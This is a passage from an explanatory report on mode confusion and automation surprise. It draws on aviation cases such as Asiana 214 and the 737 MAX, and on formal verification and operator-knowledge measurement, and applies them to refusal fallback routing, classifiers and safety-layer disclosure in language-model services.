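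Rushby reduced the autopilot to two facts, its climb mode and whether capture was armed. He left out speeds, climb rates and exact heights because only the mode changes mattered. His version of the pilot's mental model was simpler still: once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot disarms it. The two descriptions agree as long as this condition holds:

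pilot expects the climb to stop = (capture is armed) or (autopilot is levelling off).

The model checker looked for any sequence of events that broke the condition. It found one in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer. The sequence was to arm capture, approach the altitude and then select a climb rate, which is essentially what the captain had done.

The attempts to repair the design are probably more instructive. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher, and Everett Palmer of NASA had already found the fault by reading a formal description of the autopilot. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby put their repair into his model, the checker found that a pilot who set the autopilot to hold its present height during a climb would now disarm capture without meaning to. He undid that part of the change, and the checker then found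 that pressing the capture button a second time during levelling-off disarmed capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. The two descriptions matched throughout only after Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode.

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, so this is hardly a criticism of them. But it suggests that an analyst should repeat the whole comparison after every fix, however small, which is easy when the check takes a quarter of a second.

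Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture was armed could become wrong at any moment, and the checker found many disagreements. He then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the modelled pilot look at it before every action. With these changes, no pilot action led to a surprise, because the pilot could read the mode from the light instead of having to remember it.

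Rushby thinks tests with real pilots are still necessary, but they can cover only a small fraction of the ways the automation and the pilot might interact. A model checker covers all of them, but with a much cruder model of the pilot. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* and justify it on the similar grounds that people have difficulty anticipating failures caused by unexpected interactions between parts of a system.

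### Design features that invite mode confusion

An analyst with less time can look for design features that have confused operators before. Leveson and her colleagues drew up a list of such features, partly from Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots. The list changed over time. Rushby put it at about 15 items, but one version has six categories. The examples in the right-hand column below are inferences from aviation that apply those six categories to the language-model services in the inventory.

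| Feature | What it means | Example in a language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The operator or the machine can read a signal in more than one way | One OpenAI error code covers both a blocked request and lost access |
| Inconsistent behaviour | A command that usually has one effect has another in some situations | Anthropic's fallback setting rescues an ordinary request but causes an error in a batch |
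| Indirect mode change | The system changes mode without a command from the operator | One user's suspicious traffic cuts off a whole organisation |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The system overrides or ignores a command | An agent's safety settings replace the stricter ones an administrator chose for the model |
| Unintended side effect | A command does something else as well | Turning on fallback for refused requests also redirects later, harmless ones |
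| Poor feedback | The operator cannot tell what the system is doing | An answer that Microsoft's filter never checked arrives with the usual success code |

The list works well as prompts for a design review but less well as a test, because almost any useful automation has some of these features. Automatic braking, for instance, is an indirect mode change that few drivers would want to approve first. The list also depends on a reader noticing the feature, and even Leveson and Palmer did not report the side effect of their own repair.

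Such features survive partly because of what designers focus on. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, argue that designers concentrate on how software turns inputs into outputs and on technical problems inside the computer. A designer with those priorities may see nothing wrong with an exception to a rule if the software handles it correctly.

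### Asiana flight 214

This kind of exception contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that gives pilots vertical guidance to the runway was out of service. The captain at the controls was experienced but new to the 777, and an instructor was supervising him.

The aircraft was too high on the approach. At about 1,600 feet the captain selected a mode that flies the aircraft to a preset altitude. The crew had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Pulling the levers back manually put the *autothrottle*, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot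 put them.

The captain believed that the autothrottle would still control the speed. A 777's inactive autothrottle usually engages by itself if the aircraft gets too slow, but not in HOLD mode. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the crew's target of 137 knots. They tried to abandon the landing at less than 100 feet, but the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

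In Degani and Heymann's terms this was an augmenting state, because the captain's mental model included a transition from "too slow" to "autothrottle adds power" that did not exist in HOLD. In Leveson's terms it was inconsistent behaviour, since the protection worked in other modes and pilots had good reason to expect it in HOLD too.

A test pilot from the US Federal Aviation Administration had already raised the exception as a concern during certification of the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle had the same gap, and Boeing added a note to the 787's manual. European regulators recommended removing such exceptions. A comparison on paper of the autothrottle's behaviour and pilots' expectations would probably have found the gap too, as long as someone wrote down the expectation that low speed always brings more power, though this is easier to say after the accident.

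The exception was only part of the cause, since a crew that misunderstood the automation but watched the airspeed would have avoided the crash. The NTSB listed as causes the crew's mismanagement of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing, along with the captain's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, as contributing factors.

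### A worked example: sticky routing

The same method works on a language-model service if the provider documents its modes well enough. Anthropic does so for *sticky routing*, a feature of its server-side fallback. After a substitute model answers a refused request, the API records which model served the conversation. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation that include the fallback setting go straight to the substitute, without running the model the developer requested. This saves the developer from paying for attempts that the classifiers would predictably decline again.

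The response at the first handover contains a fallback block, a marker that names the old and new models. Later responses have no marker because no model declined anything on those turns.

The machine therefore has two modes. In *normal* mode, each request goes to the primary model, which is the one the developer requested. If it refuses, the substitute answers with a marker and the machine switches to *sticky* mode. In that mode, each request with the fallback setting goes to the substitute, and no marker appears. The machine returns to normal when the record lapses, again without a marker. Anthropic describes the routing as "best-effort" and warns developers that the API may try the primary model again at any time, so the machine can return to normal before the hour is up.

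If the operator watches only for the marker, the operator's diagram will show the substitute answering whenever a marker appears and the primary model answering otherwise. The table compares the two diagrams over four turns of a streamed conversation.

| Turn | What happens | Marker | The marker-watcher's conclusion | Model named as the stream opens | Models in the attempt record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
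| 1 | The primary model answers | No | Primary (right) | Primary | Primary |
| 2 | A classifier declines before any output and the substitute answers | Yes | Substitute (right) | Substitute | Both |
| 3 | A harmless question goes straight to the substitute | No | Primary (wrong) | Substitute | Substitute |
| 4 | The record has lapsed; the primary starts to answer, a classifier stops it, and the substitute finishes | Yes | Substitute finished (right) | Primary | Both |

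Turn 3 is an error state that can persist over many turns. If a user asks 20 harmless follow-up questions while the record remains in effect, the substitute model writes 21 answers, but a developer who relies on the marker counts only one. The developer might then blame the primary model for a drop in quality or credit it with the substitute's work. A test that sent a single refused request and checked for the marker would pass without detecting this error.

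Operators who have heard of sticky routing can still misjudge how long it lasts. If a developer thinks it lasts for the whole conversation, their mental model is missing the transition back to the primary model, which is a blocking state. If they expect the next harmless question to bring the primary model back, their mental model includes a transition that the system lacks, which is an augmenting state.

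Operators can correct this misreading by checking two other parts of the response. The model field shows which model produced the answer, and the attempt record, which Anthropic calls usage.iterations, lists every model that ran. On turn 3, the model field shows the substitute, and the attempt record has a "fallback_message" entry but no entry for the primary model.

The model field can also mislead when answers are streamed. On turn 4 the stream opens with the primary model's name because that model started the answer, so a program that reads the name only once, at the start, would attribute the whole answer to it. A program that checks only for the marker detects the fallback on turn 4 but not on turn 3, and one that checks only the opening model name does the reverse. The attempt record is right on every turn, provided that the program reads it at the end and also checks the stop reason,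 since a substitute that refuses also leaves a fallback entry.

If the operator's rule uses the attempt record instead of the marker, the two diagrams match after every turn. Like the light in Rushby's cockpit, the record means the operator no longer has to remember whether a refusal happened half an hour ago. But the pilot could read the light before acting, while the attempt record arrives only with the answer. The operator therefore learns which model answered but still cannot be sure which will answer next.

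*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) draws a similar distinction for systems that drivers operate. An *interface ambiguity* is a failure to communicate the system's internal state effectively to the driver, and a *system ambiguity* is a specification that can produce systems that behave differently. The paper reports 52 mode changes with at least one interface problem, and 23 in which the specification did not settle what should happen, all caused by three major ambiguities. Better monitoring can fix the interface ambiguity in sticky routing, but only Anthropic could make the routing itself predictable. A developer who needs every answer from one model, say for a quality comparison, should check which model produced each answer and discard those from other models.

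### Assessment methods in air traffic control

Most organisations that assess safety already have a method, but it may not cover mode confusion. In *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*, Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues reviewed the methods available to air traffic control, where providers want more automation but have little operating experience to judge it by. The researchers, most of them at Sweden's air navigation service, compared the methods' written principles but did not test them on a real system.

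They describe 16 methods, the oldest from 1949, and conclude that 15 offer no explicit help in finding automation surprises. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, for example, an analyst takes one component at a time and considers how it could fail and what would follow. Nothing failed in the MD-88 simulator, so the analyst would have had no failure to enter. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. It can include an automation surprise only if the analyst has already thought of it.

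The exception is Leveson's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA. It treats the operator and the automation as parts of a control loop. The operator gives commands, receives feedback, and uses beliefs about the system's state to choose the next command. Because those beliefs are part of the model, the analyst has to ask how each could become false. For sticky routing, the command is a request, the feedback is whatever the developer's program extracts from the response, and the belief is about which model is answering. An analyst who asked how that belief could become false would soon find the missing marker.

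*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) has since adapted STPA to systems that people and automated controllers run together. STPA can cover things a state diagram can't, such as organisations and safety culture, but it relies on the analyst's judgement and does not search every sequence of events. The two methods probably work best together, with STPA used to find the operator beliefs that matter and a state diagram used to test each one.

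### What a comparison on paper can miss

The results are only as accurate as the diagram of the machine. Rushby wrote that he had "no idea" whether his model matched the real autopilot, because he meant only to demonstrate the method. A developer who draws a provider's service from its documentation is in a similar position, and the documentation may change within months. The developer can check some of the diagram's arrows easily, for example by sending a harmless follow-up after a refusal in a test conversation and seeing which models appear in the attempt record.

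Learned components are harder to diagram. Nobody can draw the boundary between the requests a safety classifier accepts and those it declines, because it comes from training rather than a list of rules. An analyst can still draw the classifier as a component that may accept or decline any request, as the sticky-routing example does. Rushby did the same when he let his simulated aircraft arrive at an altitude without first coming near it. A loose diagram allows everything the real system can do and more, so if the checker finds no route to a bad state in the diagram, the real system has none either. The looseness also causes some false alarms, which the analyst removes by adding detail.

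This approach covers what happens after a refusal, but not which requests are refused. A diagram cannot confirm a developer's belief that the classifier will accept questions about the company's own servers. The language model is even harder to diagram, because its answers to the same request vary and its quality can change gradually, without a distinct transition that an arrow could mark.

The operator's diagram is an assumption too, since nobody can observe a mental model directly. Rushby proposed using plausible models, such as those drawn from training materials. He also suggested treating the instruction manual as the operator's model and comparing it with the machine, or testing a pilot's model of one aircraft against another aircraft. A developer could similarly compare last year's documentation with this year's service. But the method does not help with an operator who knows the right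 model and fails to recall it, or who is too busy to look.

Interviews can supply better material. Meyer and colleagues cite one study in which 20 pilots described 48 automation surprises, which the researchers sorted into nine categories. They also cite a survey in which pilots each reported about three surprises a year, without severe consequences. The comparison on paper doesn't show how often surprises happen. It also treats every mismatch alike, so an analyst has to rank them by what the operator would do while mistaken. A pilot who waits for power that isn't coming has seconds to react, while a developer who credits an answer to the wrong model may lose a day's work.

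## Measuring what operators know

A comparison on paper shows where operators could go wrong, but it starts from a guess about what they believe. Asking operators whether they understand the system is the obvious way to check that guess and one of the weakest, because they can't report gaps in their understanding that they don't know about.

How to measure operators' knowledge depends on which kind of knowledge is in question. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti et al., 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO on how cars communicate with drivers, describes a distinction drawn by SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute. *General* mode confusion is a faulty mental model of the system, while *transient* mode confusion is not knowing whether a particular function is on at the moment. This is close to Mauro's distinction between the two causes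 of surprise. A written test can find general confusion, but transient confusion appears only during work or a simulation of it.

The table lists the main methods, with examples that apply them by inference to a language-model service.

| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "How well do you understand what happens when a classifier refuses a request?" | Gaps the operator is unaware of |
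| Factual question | "Which status code comes with a refusal from Anthropic's classifiers?" | Whether the operator will recall the answer at work |
| Prediction | "A classifier refuses a request while the fallback model is at its rate limit. What comes back?" | Whether the operator would notice that this had happened |
| Probe during a simulation | Pause a replayed session and ask, "Which model wrote the last answer?" | What the operator knew between pauses |
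| Behaviour | Count how many of the substitute model's answers the developer flags | Why the operator acted or failed to act |

### Self-report

Self-report measures confidence, which can rise while performance falls. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study by George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, in automated and manual modes, and rated their *situation awareness*, or grasp of what was happening around them. Drivers under automation rated their awareness higher than active drivers did, but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true of both foreseeable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign. With only the ratings, the researchers might have concluded that automation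 makes drivers more alert.

Nasser attributes the gap to inaccurate mental models. The reaction distances could have other explanations, since a driver who has seen the pedestrian may wait a moment for the car to brake. Downes gives no sample size and no figure for the delay, so the study is better evidence that self-ratings can mislead than of how much they mislead.

Questionnaires are more reliable when they ask about something people can judge directly, such as a display. TNO built one for the Dutch transport ministry to check whether an automated car gives its driver "clear and unambiguous" information. Souman, Post and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs*, began with 15 statements that people rate on a seven-point scale. They had 99 people apply the statements to six displays, some deliberately unclear. Because some statements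 drew very similar answers, the researchers cut the list to nine, which still separated the clear displays from the unclear ones. In a second test, 23 people watched film clips of a car switching into or out of automated driving, and the nine statements again separated the good designs from the bad.

TNO later tested the questionnaire in a driving simulator, as Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*. The researchers added displays of intermediate quality and recruited people with and without experience of driver assistance to find out whether the questionnaire still worked under more realistic conditions.

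The scale rates the display rather than the driver's knowledge. The Royal Majesty's console would probably have scored well on the night of the grounding, because it showed a steady position in a familiar format. Souman and colleagues also tried questions meant to test comprehension more objectively, but these proved less useful than the ratings. They point out that the scale does not cover how drivers respond to the display, and that an assessor would need a benchmark display to judge a score.

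### Factual questions

Factual questions have right answers, so they can reveal gaps in a confident operator's knowledge. In a study published in 2017, researchers described five events in which aircraft automation had behaved unexpectedly and asked 202 airline pilots to explain each one. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% depending on the event, and it fell as the automation became more complex. The pilots' scores were unrelated to their flight experience, their experience with automation or where they had trained on it.

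Fewer than a fifth of the pilots could explain one of the five events, and an average over all five would have hidden this. A test of safety layers should therefore report a separate score for each layer. Years in the job are apparently a poor measure of what an operator knows.

The marking sheet must also be correct, and the manual alone may not be enough to write it. Before road tests of a BMW 740d, van der Ploeg and colleagues drew a diagram of its modes from the owner's handbook. The handbook said that the car automatically offers a hands-off driving mode once the conditions are met, which the researchers took to mean that the car would switch by itself. On the road, the dashboard showed that the mode was ready, but the car switched only when the driver let go of the wheel. A driver who had read the handbook the same way would have got full marks on a test based on that reading, despite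 being wrong about the car. The marking sheet for a language-model service should therefore draw on the inventory's notes of what each layer did when someone triggered it, where those notes exist.

Even a correct answer on a test is weak evidence of what an operator will do at work. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, apparently knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but this knowledge did not help them.

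### Predictions and simulations

In a prediction test, the tester describes a situation and the operator says what the system will do. Mismatches between the two diagrams are a good source of questions. For sticky routing, the tester might write: "Ten minutes ago a classifier declined a request and the substitute model answered. The user now asks something harmless in the same conversation. Which model will probably answer, and will a marker appear?" An operator who expects the original model to answer has the misunderstanding suggested by the mismatch in the diagrams.

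This question is a weak test of noticing because it reveals that a classifier declined something ten minutes ago, which an operator in service would have to notice unaided. To test noticing, the tester has to include the event in realistic work without pointing it out.

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods used both approaches with airline pilots. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises with flight-management computers, then gave experienced pilots simulator tasks designed to expose gaps in their knowledge. Pilots who handled routine tasks well showed gaps in unusual, time-critical situations. A survey of ordinary flying would probably have missed some of these gaps, because a pilot can go years without encountering a situation that exposes them.

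A tester can also pause a simulation to question participants. In *Who is driving?*, De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) designed and tested a measure of mode confusion for SWOV. They searched the manuals and owners' forums of two production cars for likely causes of confusion and built mock-ups of the cars in a virtual-reality driving simulator. They then halted the drive from time to time and asked participants which mode they thought the car was in, a method called a *freeze probe*. Van der Ploeg and colleagues call the results promising. The study was a proof of concept, but the freeze probe measures transient confusion more directly than a questionnaire can.

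Freezing the simulation may change how people behave afterwards, and someone who has been asked about the mode once will probably start checking it. Festa, Bracken and colleagues (2024), in *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction*, add that questions during or after a task measure awareness only at one moment. They looked for a continuous measure using sensors that record the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. Few companies will fit their developers with these sensors. A simpler precaution is to vary the timing of the pauses and include some when nothing has changed, so that people can't infer a change from being asked.

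### Inferring knowledge from behaviour

Testers can watch operators work instead of questioning them, but must then guess why the operators acted as they did. Researchers often count behaviour that suits the active mode as awareness and behaviour that doesn't as confusion. *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, a paper on assessing mode awareness in automated driving, questions how robust this inference is. For example, a driver who always keeps both hands on the wheel looks aware in every mode that requires it, but may not know which mode is active.

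A driver who understands the mode can also look confused about it. In one of TNO's road tests, the BMW was driving itself in slow motorway traffic when the vehicles ahead sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the pedals have no effect in that mode unless the driver is gripping the wheel, and he was only touching it lightly. He had reacted straight away but did not know he had to grip the wheel. His takeover time alone would have suggested that he was slow to realise he had to drive. The tester needed the driver's spoken account, given as it happened, to know that he wasn't.

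An observer can also catch confusion that a driver would never report. Van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise three road studies of driver assistance. In one, drivers of a Tesla Model S sometimes believed that the car was steering when it was controlling only its speed, or was not assisting at all. They often discovered the mistake through the car's odd behaviour or a prompt from the researchers, rather than from the display. In another, drivers often mistook the mode even though they were alert and keen to stay in control. In the third, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley recorded six months of her own driving in a Model S, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The confusion led to no hazards in the three studies, but it suggests that people who own or regularly drive such a car do not always know what it is doing.

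### How often surprises happen

Laboratory studies can show that automation surprises operators, but not how often this happens on ordinary working days. For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts therefore surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about routine flights, asking each to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

The researchers estimated that each pilot has about three such surprises a year. The median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one surprise per 110 flights. In 90% of the events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event led to damage. If a tenth of the surprises are serious enough to report, a pilot will have a reportable one about every three years.

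These figures cover only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. The officers of the Royal Majesty would have reported no surprises for more than 30 hours, while their knowledge of the ship's position was at its worst. The pilots also volunteered for the survey, and those with a memorable surprise to report may have been more willing to take part. The rate is a poor guide for developers, who watch their systems far less closely and could easily have more mismatches between what they believe and what the system is doing, yet notice fewer of them.

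The number of surprises operators report is also a poor measure of how little they know. In *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 20 people in the back of a car that seemed to drive itself along Dutch motorways but was driven by someone behind a partition. Participants watched videos and were interviewed afterwards. Some of the car's manoeuvres surprised them even when it was driving correctly. Dong and colleagues also cite an argument by Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton that experienced users may be more prone to surprise than novices because they have firmer expectations. A company whose operators report more surprises after a briefing should therefore not assume that the briefing failed, because the operators may have started to notice more.

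### Overtrust or a wrong mental model

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the same 200 questionnaires to test two explanations of why surprises happen. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute surprises to overtrust, in which people become complacent and stop checking automation that has worked well for a long time. Amy Rankin and colleagues attribute them to *sensemaking*, the continual effort to fit what one sees to what one expects. People explain away odd signs until the mismatch is too large, then revise their picture of what is happening.

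De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each explanation and compared them with the replies about each pilot's most recent surprise.

| Question | Prediction from overtrust | Prediction from sensemaking | Pilots' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a marked fall |
| Who noticed the problem? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alarm, 5% a colleague |
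| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% included a system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input, 19% lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the replies fit sensemaking on all three points. They accept that pilots may also prefer to remember solving a problem themselves, though they consider this explanation slightly far-fetched. The case is weaker than the table suggests because a survey of surprises leaves out mismatches that nobody noticed, and those are the cases in which overtrust would do the most harm.

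The replies about causes are even harder to interpret. The most common answer was that the system had malfunctioned, and De Boer and Dekker count this as evidence that the pilots did not understand it. They reason that certified aircraft systems rarely break, so a pilot who thinks one has broken is more likely to have the wrong mental model. That is plausible, but it means that much of the evidence for a knowledge gap comes from pilots who reported a malfunction.

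The percentages for causes also seem to have different bases. Pilots could give several causes, and they gave 315 for 180 events. The 63% for malfunction must be a share of events, because 63% of 315 would be more than 180. But the 12% for overtrust is 38 out of 315 causes. As a share of events it is 21%, which is close to the 19% for lack of knowledge and possibly above it, depending on how the researchers calculated that figure. When the survey asked about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge only slightly above overtrust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

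The finding on trust looks the most reliable. Most pilots trusted the automation as much after a surprise as before, so a provider shouldn't rely on surprises to make operators more careful. The survey gives weaker evidence about which explanation is right, and both could be true of the same pilot on different days.

### What users of language models understand

Knowing how a system works does not guarantee better supervision of it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one under time pressure. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it works. To test what participants did with that knowledge, the researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

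Participants who had seen the fuller explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use. But they tended to accept a higher proportion of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers had expected them to catch more of the mistakes, and suggest that understanding the assistant may have made them trust it too much.

This is one experiment with a small sample, and its eight-person pilot had instead suggested that the fuller video helped. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions accepted by people with the basic video contained errors, against 11% for those with the fuller one. Spotting a spelling mistake also takes no knowledge of language models, so the explanation was unlikely to help with that task. Knowing that a fallback model exists might be more useful to a developer trying to work out why answers have become worse. Still, anyone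 who had only quizzed these participants would have judged the fuller explanation a success.

Rismani and colleagues studied how people use an assistant's suggestions, not whether professional users know about classifiers, filters and model switching. A company can measure that knowledge directly among its own developers. It could replay 40 responses from its service, including some from the primary model, some from the substitute and some that Microsoft's filter had failed to check. Using their normal dashboard, the developers would say which model produced each response and whether the filter had screened it. If they do badly, the company can repeat the exercise with the full response visible. If developers then succeed, the dashboard had left out information they knew to look for. Those who still fail need an explanation of the layers.

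### Scoring predictions

Suppose a company describes a set of cases to its operators and asks whether the system will handle each one. The system handles half of them. The numbers in this example are invented. Before a briefing, the operators say "the system will handle it" for 90% of the cases it handles and 60% of the cases it does not. After the briefing, the figures are 75% and 45%.

The apparent effect of the briefing depends on the mix of cases in the test. Before the briefing, the operators correctly judged 90% of the cases the system handles and 40% of those it doesn't. Afterwards they correctly judged 75% and 55%. Because the test was split evenly between the two kinds of case, the overall score stayed at 65%. A test made up entirely of failures would have shown an improvement from 40% to 55%. If the system handled 95% of the test cases, which might be realistic, the score would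 have dropped from 87.5% to 74%.

*Signal detection theory* separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their tendency to say yes. In this setting, "yes" means that the operator expects the system to handle a case. A *hit* is a yes when the system does handle it, and a *false alarm* is a yes when it doesn't. The name "false alarm" is awkward here because it refers to the dangerous error, in which the operator relies on protection that isn't there.

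Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the operator an impression of how likely the system is to cope. These impressions vary, but they are stronger on average for the cases the system handles. Plotted on a graph, they form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for the cases the system handles and one for the cases it doesn't. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. An operator with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The *criterion*, written c, is how strong an impression has to be before the operator says the system will cope, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative criterion means the operator leans towards saying it will.

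The formulas use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.9) is 1.28.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 90% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
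| After the briefing | 75% | 45% | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.80 | −0.27 |

The criterion moved towards zero, so the operators became more cautious. Their sensitivity did not improve and may have fallen, so they were no better informed. If their d′ had stayed at 1.03 while false alarms fell to 45%, their hit rate would have been 82%, not 75%. A briefing that taught them about the layers might have kept the hit rate at 90% and cut false alarms to 30%, which would give a d′ of 1.81.

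The fall in sensitivity could be due to chance, depending on the size of the test. With 100 answers for each kind of case, before and after, the change in d′ has a standard error of about 0.28, which is larger than the fall of 0.23. The company would need nearly 600 answers of each kind to be reasonably sure that a fall of this size was not chance. The evidence for a shift in the criterion is much stronger, because the shift is 0.49 and its standard error is 0.14. These calculations assume that every answer is independent, but 100 answers from ten people provide less information than 100 from 100 people.

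More caution may still be worthwhile. In 1,000 cases of which the system handles 900, the operators would wrongly rely on it 60 times before the briefing and 45 times after. They would needlessly doubt it 90 times before and 225 times after. The briefing therefore adds nine needless doubts for each mistake it prevents. That is a good trade if the operators respond to a doubt by glancing at a log, but probably not if they respond by waking a colleague.

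If operators answer yes to every handled case, z is infinite, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the number of yeses and 1 to the total before calculating each rate. Averages can also hide which failures operators misunderstand. A false-alarm rate of 60% could mean that every operator is unsure about every failure, or that all of them are wrong about the same 60% of failures and right about the rest. If the errors all concern what happens when the fallback model reaches its rate limit, the company only needs to explain that point in the next briefing.

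## Deciding what to tell operators about safety layers

Operators who do badly on a test of their knowledge may never have had the chance to learn, because providers sometimes leave a safety layer out of the manual, by accident or on purpose. Boeing deliberately left a flight-control function out of the 737 MAX manual, and Anthropic deliberately hid the workings of a safeguard in one of its language models. Both companies had reasons, and both later reversed their decisions.

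### Five levels of disclosure

A provider can choose a middle course between full secrecy and full openness about a safety layer. It can tell operators that the layer exists but not when it acts, or report every activation without revealing exactly what triggers it.

| What the operator learns | For telling | Against telling |
|---|---|---|
| That the layer exists | The operator can list it, ask about it and consider it when something odd happens | Manuals get longer, and a rare function may crowd out a common one |
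| What it covers | The operator can judge whether their own work is affected and choose another tool | A short description may be wrong at the edges, where most disputes arise |
| When it has acted | The operator can recheck that one result and report a false positive | An attacker learns that an attempt failed |
| How it changes behaviour | The operator knows whether to discard a result, repeat the request or take over | Some details help people who want to evade the layer |
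| Its exact threshold | The operator can predict when it will act | An attacker learns what to stay below, and the figure may soon be out of date |

Most arguments against disclosure are that it would overload operators or help attackers. The first concern is reasonable, and explanations can also backfire. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, better-informed participants tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions.

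Disclosing how a safety layer works can help attackers only if somebody wants to defeat it. Nobody gains by tricking a ship's position alarm, so its maker can safely publish the 200-metre threshold. A classifier that screens for biological weapons has adversaries, and publishing its exact threshold would probably help them more than it would help a chemistry teacher. The hardest decision is whether to disclose that a layer has acted, because this helps both the teacher and the attacker.

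### The 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose is steeply raised, the engine housings add lift, which makes the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

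Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if one type of sensor measured a steep angle to the oncoming air and another measured a high load on the aircraft. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, dropped the load condition, and raised the largest single movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS. If the pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and then acted again if the sensor's reading was still high.

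The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, traced how MCAS came to be missing from pilots' manuals. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing remove it from the manual and the training. He described it as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and said it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, but according to the committee, the FAA staff who judged pilot training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds.

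Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the training short. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the sessions.

The best argument for leaving MCAS out was that pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves without their input, which was to flip two switches that cut power to its motor. On this view, pilots need to know the remedy but not the cause. But the procedure depended on pilots recognising the problem quickly, and Boeing assumed they would react within about four seconds. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

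MCAS also looked different from the fault pilots had trained for, because it stopped when they corrected it and then started again. The NTSB's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* adds that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the warnings a failed angle sensor causes. In the real aircraft, the control column shook and the instruments warned that speed and altitude readings disagreed.

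On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty angle sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after using the cut-out switches, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor because it made a proper response harder.

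Boeing also kept quiet about a broken alert that was supposed to appear on the MAX's displays when the two angle sensors disagreed. In 2017, it discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, but it did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. Most MAX pilots therefore lacked an alert that their airlines had reason to think was standard.

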